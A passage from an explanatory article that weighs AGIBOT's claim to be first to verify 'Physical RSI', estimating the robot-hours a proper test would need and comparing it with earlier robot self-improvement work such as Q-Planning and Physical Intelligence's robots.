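Running the test once with all three groups would take 920 attempts, the total from the table. At five minutes each, that is about 77 robot-hours, roughly half of what the six robots in the store had available in a day. Ten runs would still be a modest project for a company of AGIBOT's size.

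### Was AGIBOT first?

Under the strict definition, AGIBOT can't have been the first to verify Physical RSI, because it hasn't reported a better improvement procedure. If "Physical RSI" means only that robots improve from their own experience, the idea is much older. Yang and Xu trace back to 1995 research on robots that keep learning after deployment, and cite work from 2024 in which robots improved their navigation using experience gathered "in the wild".

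There are also recent precedents on real robot arms. In 2025, Physical Intelligence's espresso-making and box-assembling robots had already learned from their own attempts, with some human help. 陈 reports that a method called Q-Planning raised success from 40% to 90% on one two-armed task and from 25% to 80% on another in five rounds, without new demonstrations or remote control. The method learned which of a fixed policy's proposed actions to prefer. People still reset the scene and marked each attempt.

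AGIBOT describes robots learning in a working shop, with an agent that diagnoses failures and no demonstrations or debugging by people on site. This combination may be new, since none of these earlier projects is reported to have had all three elements. It would be an advance in applying robot learning, though a narrower first than the one AGIBOT announced. Even this narrower claim is hard to confirm, because companies that run robots in warehouses and factories may have been retraining them on their own work for years without publishing it.
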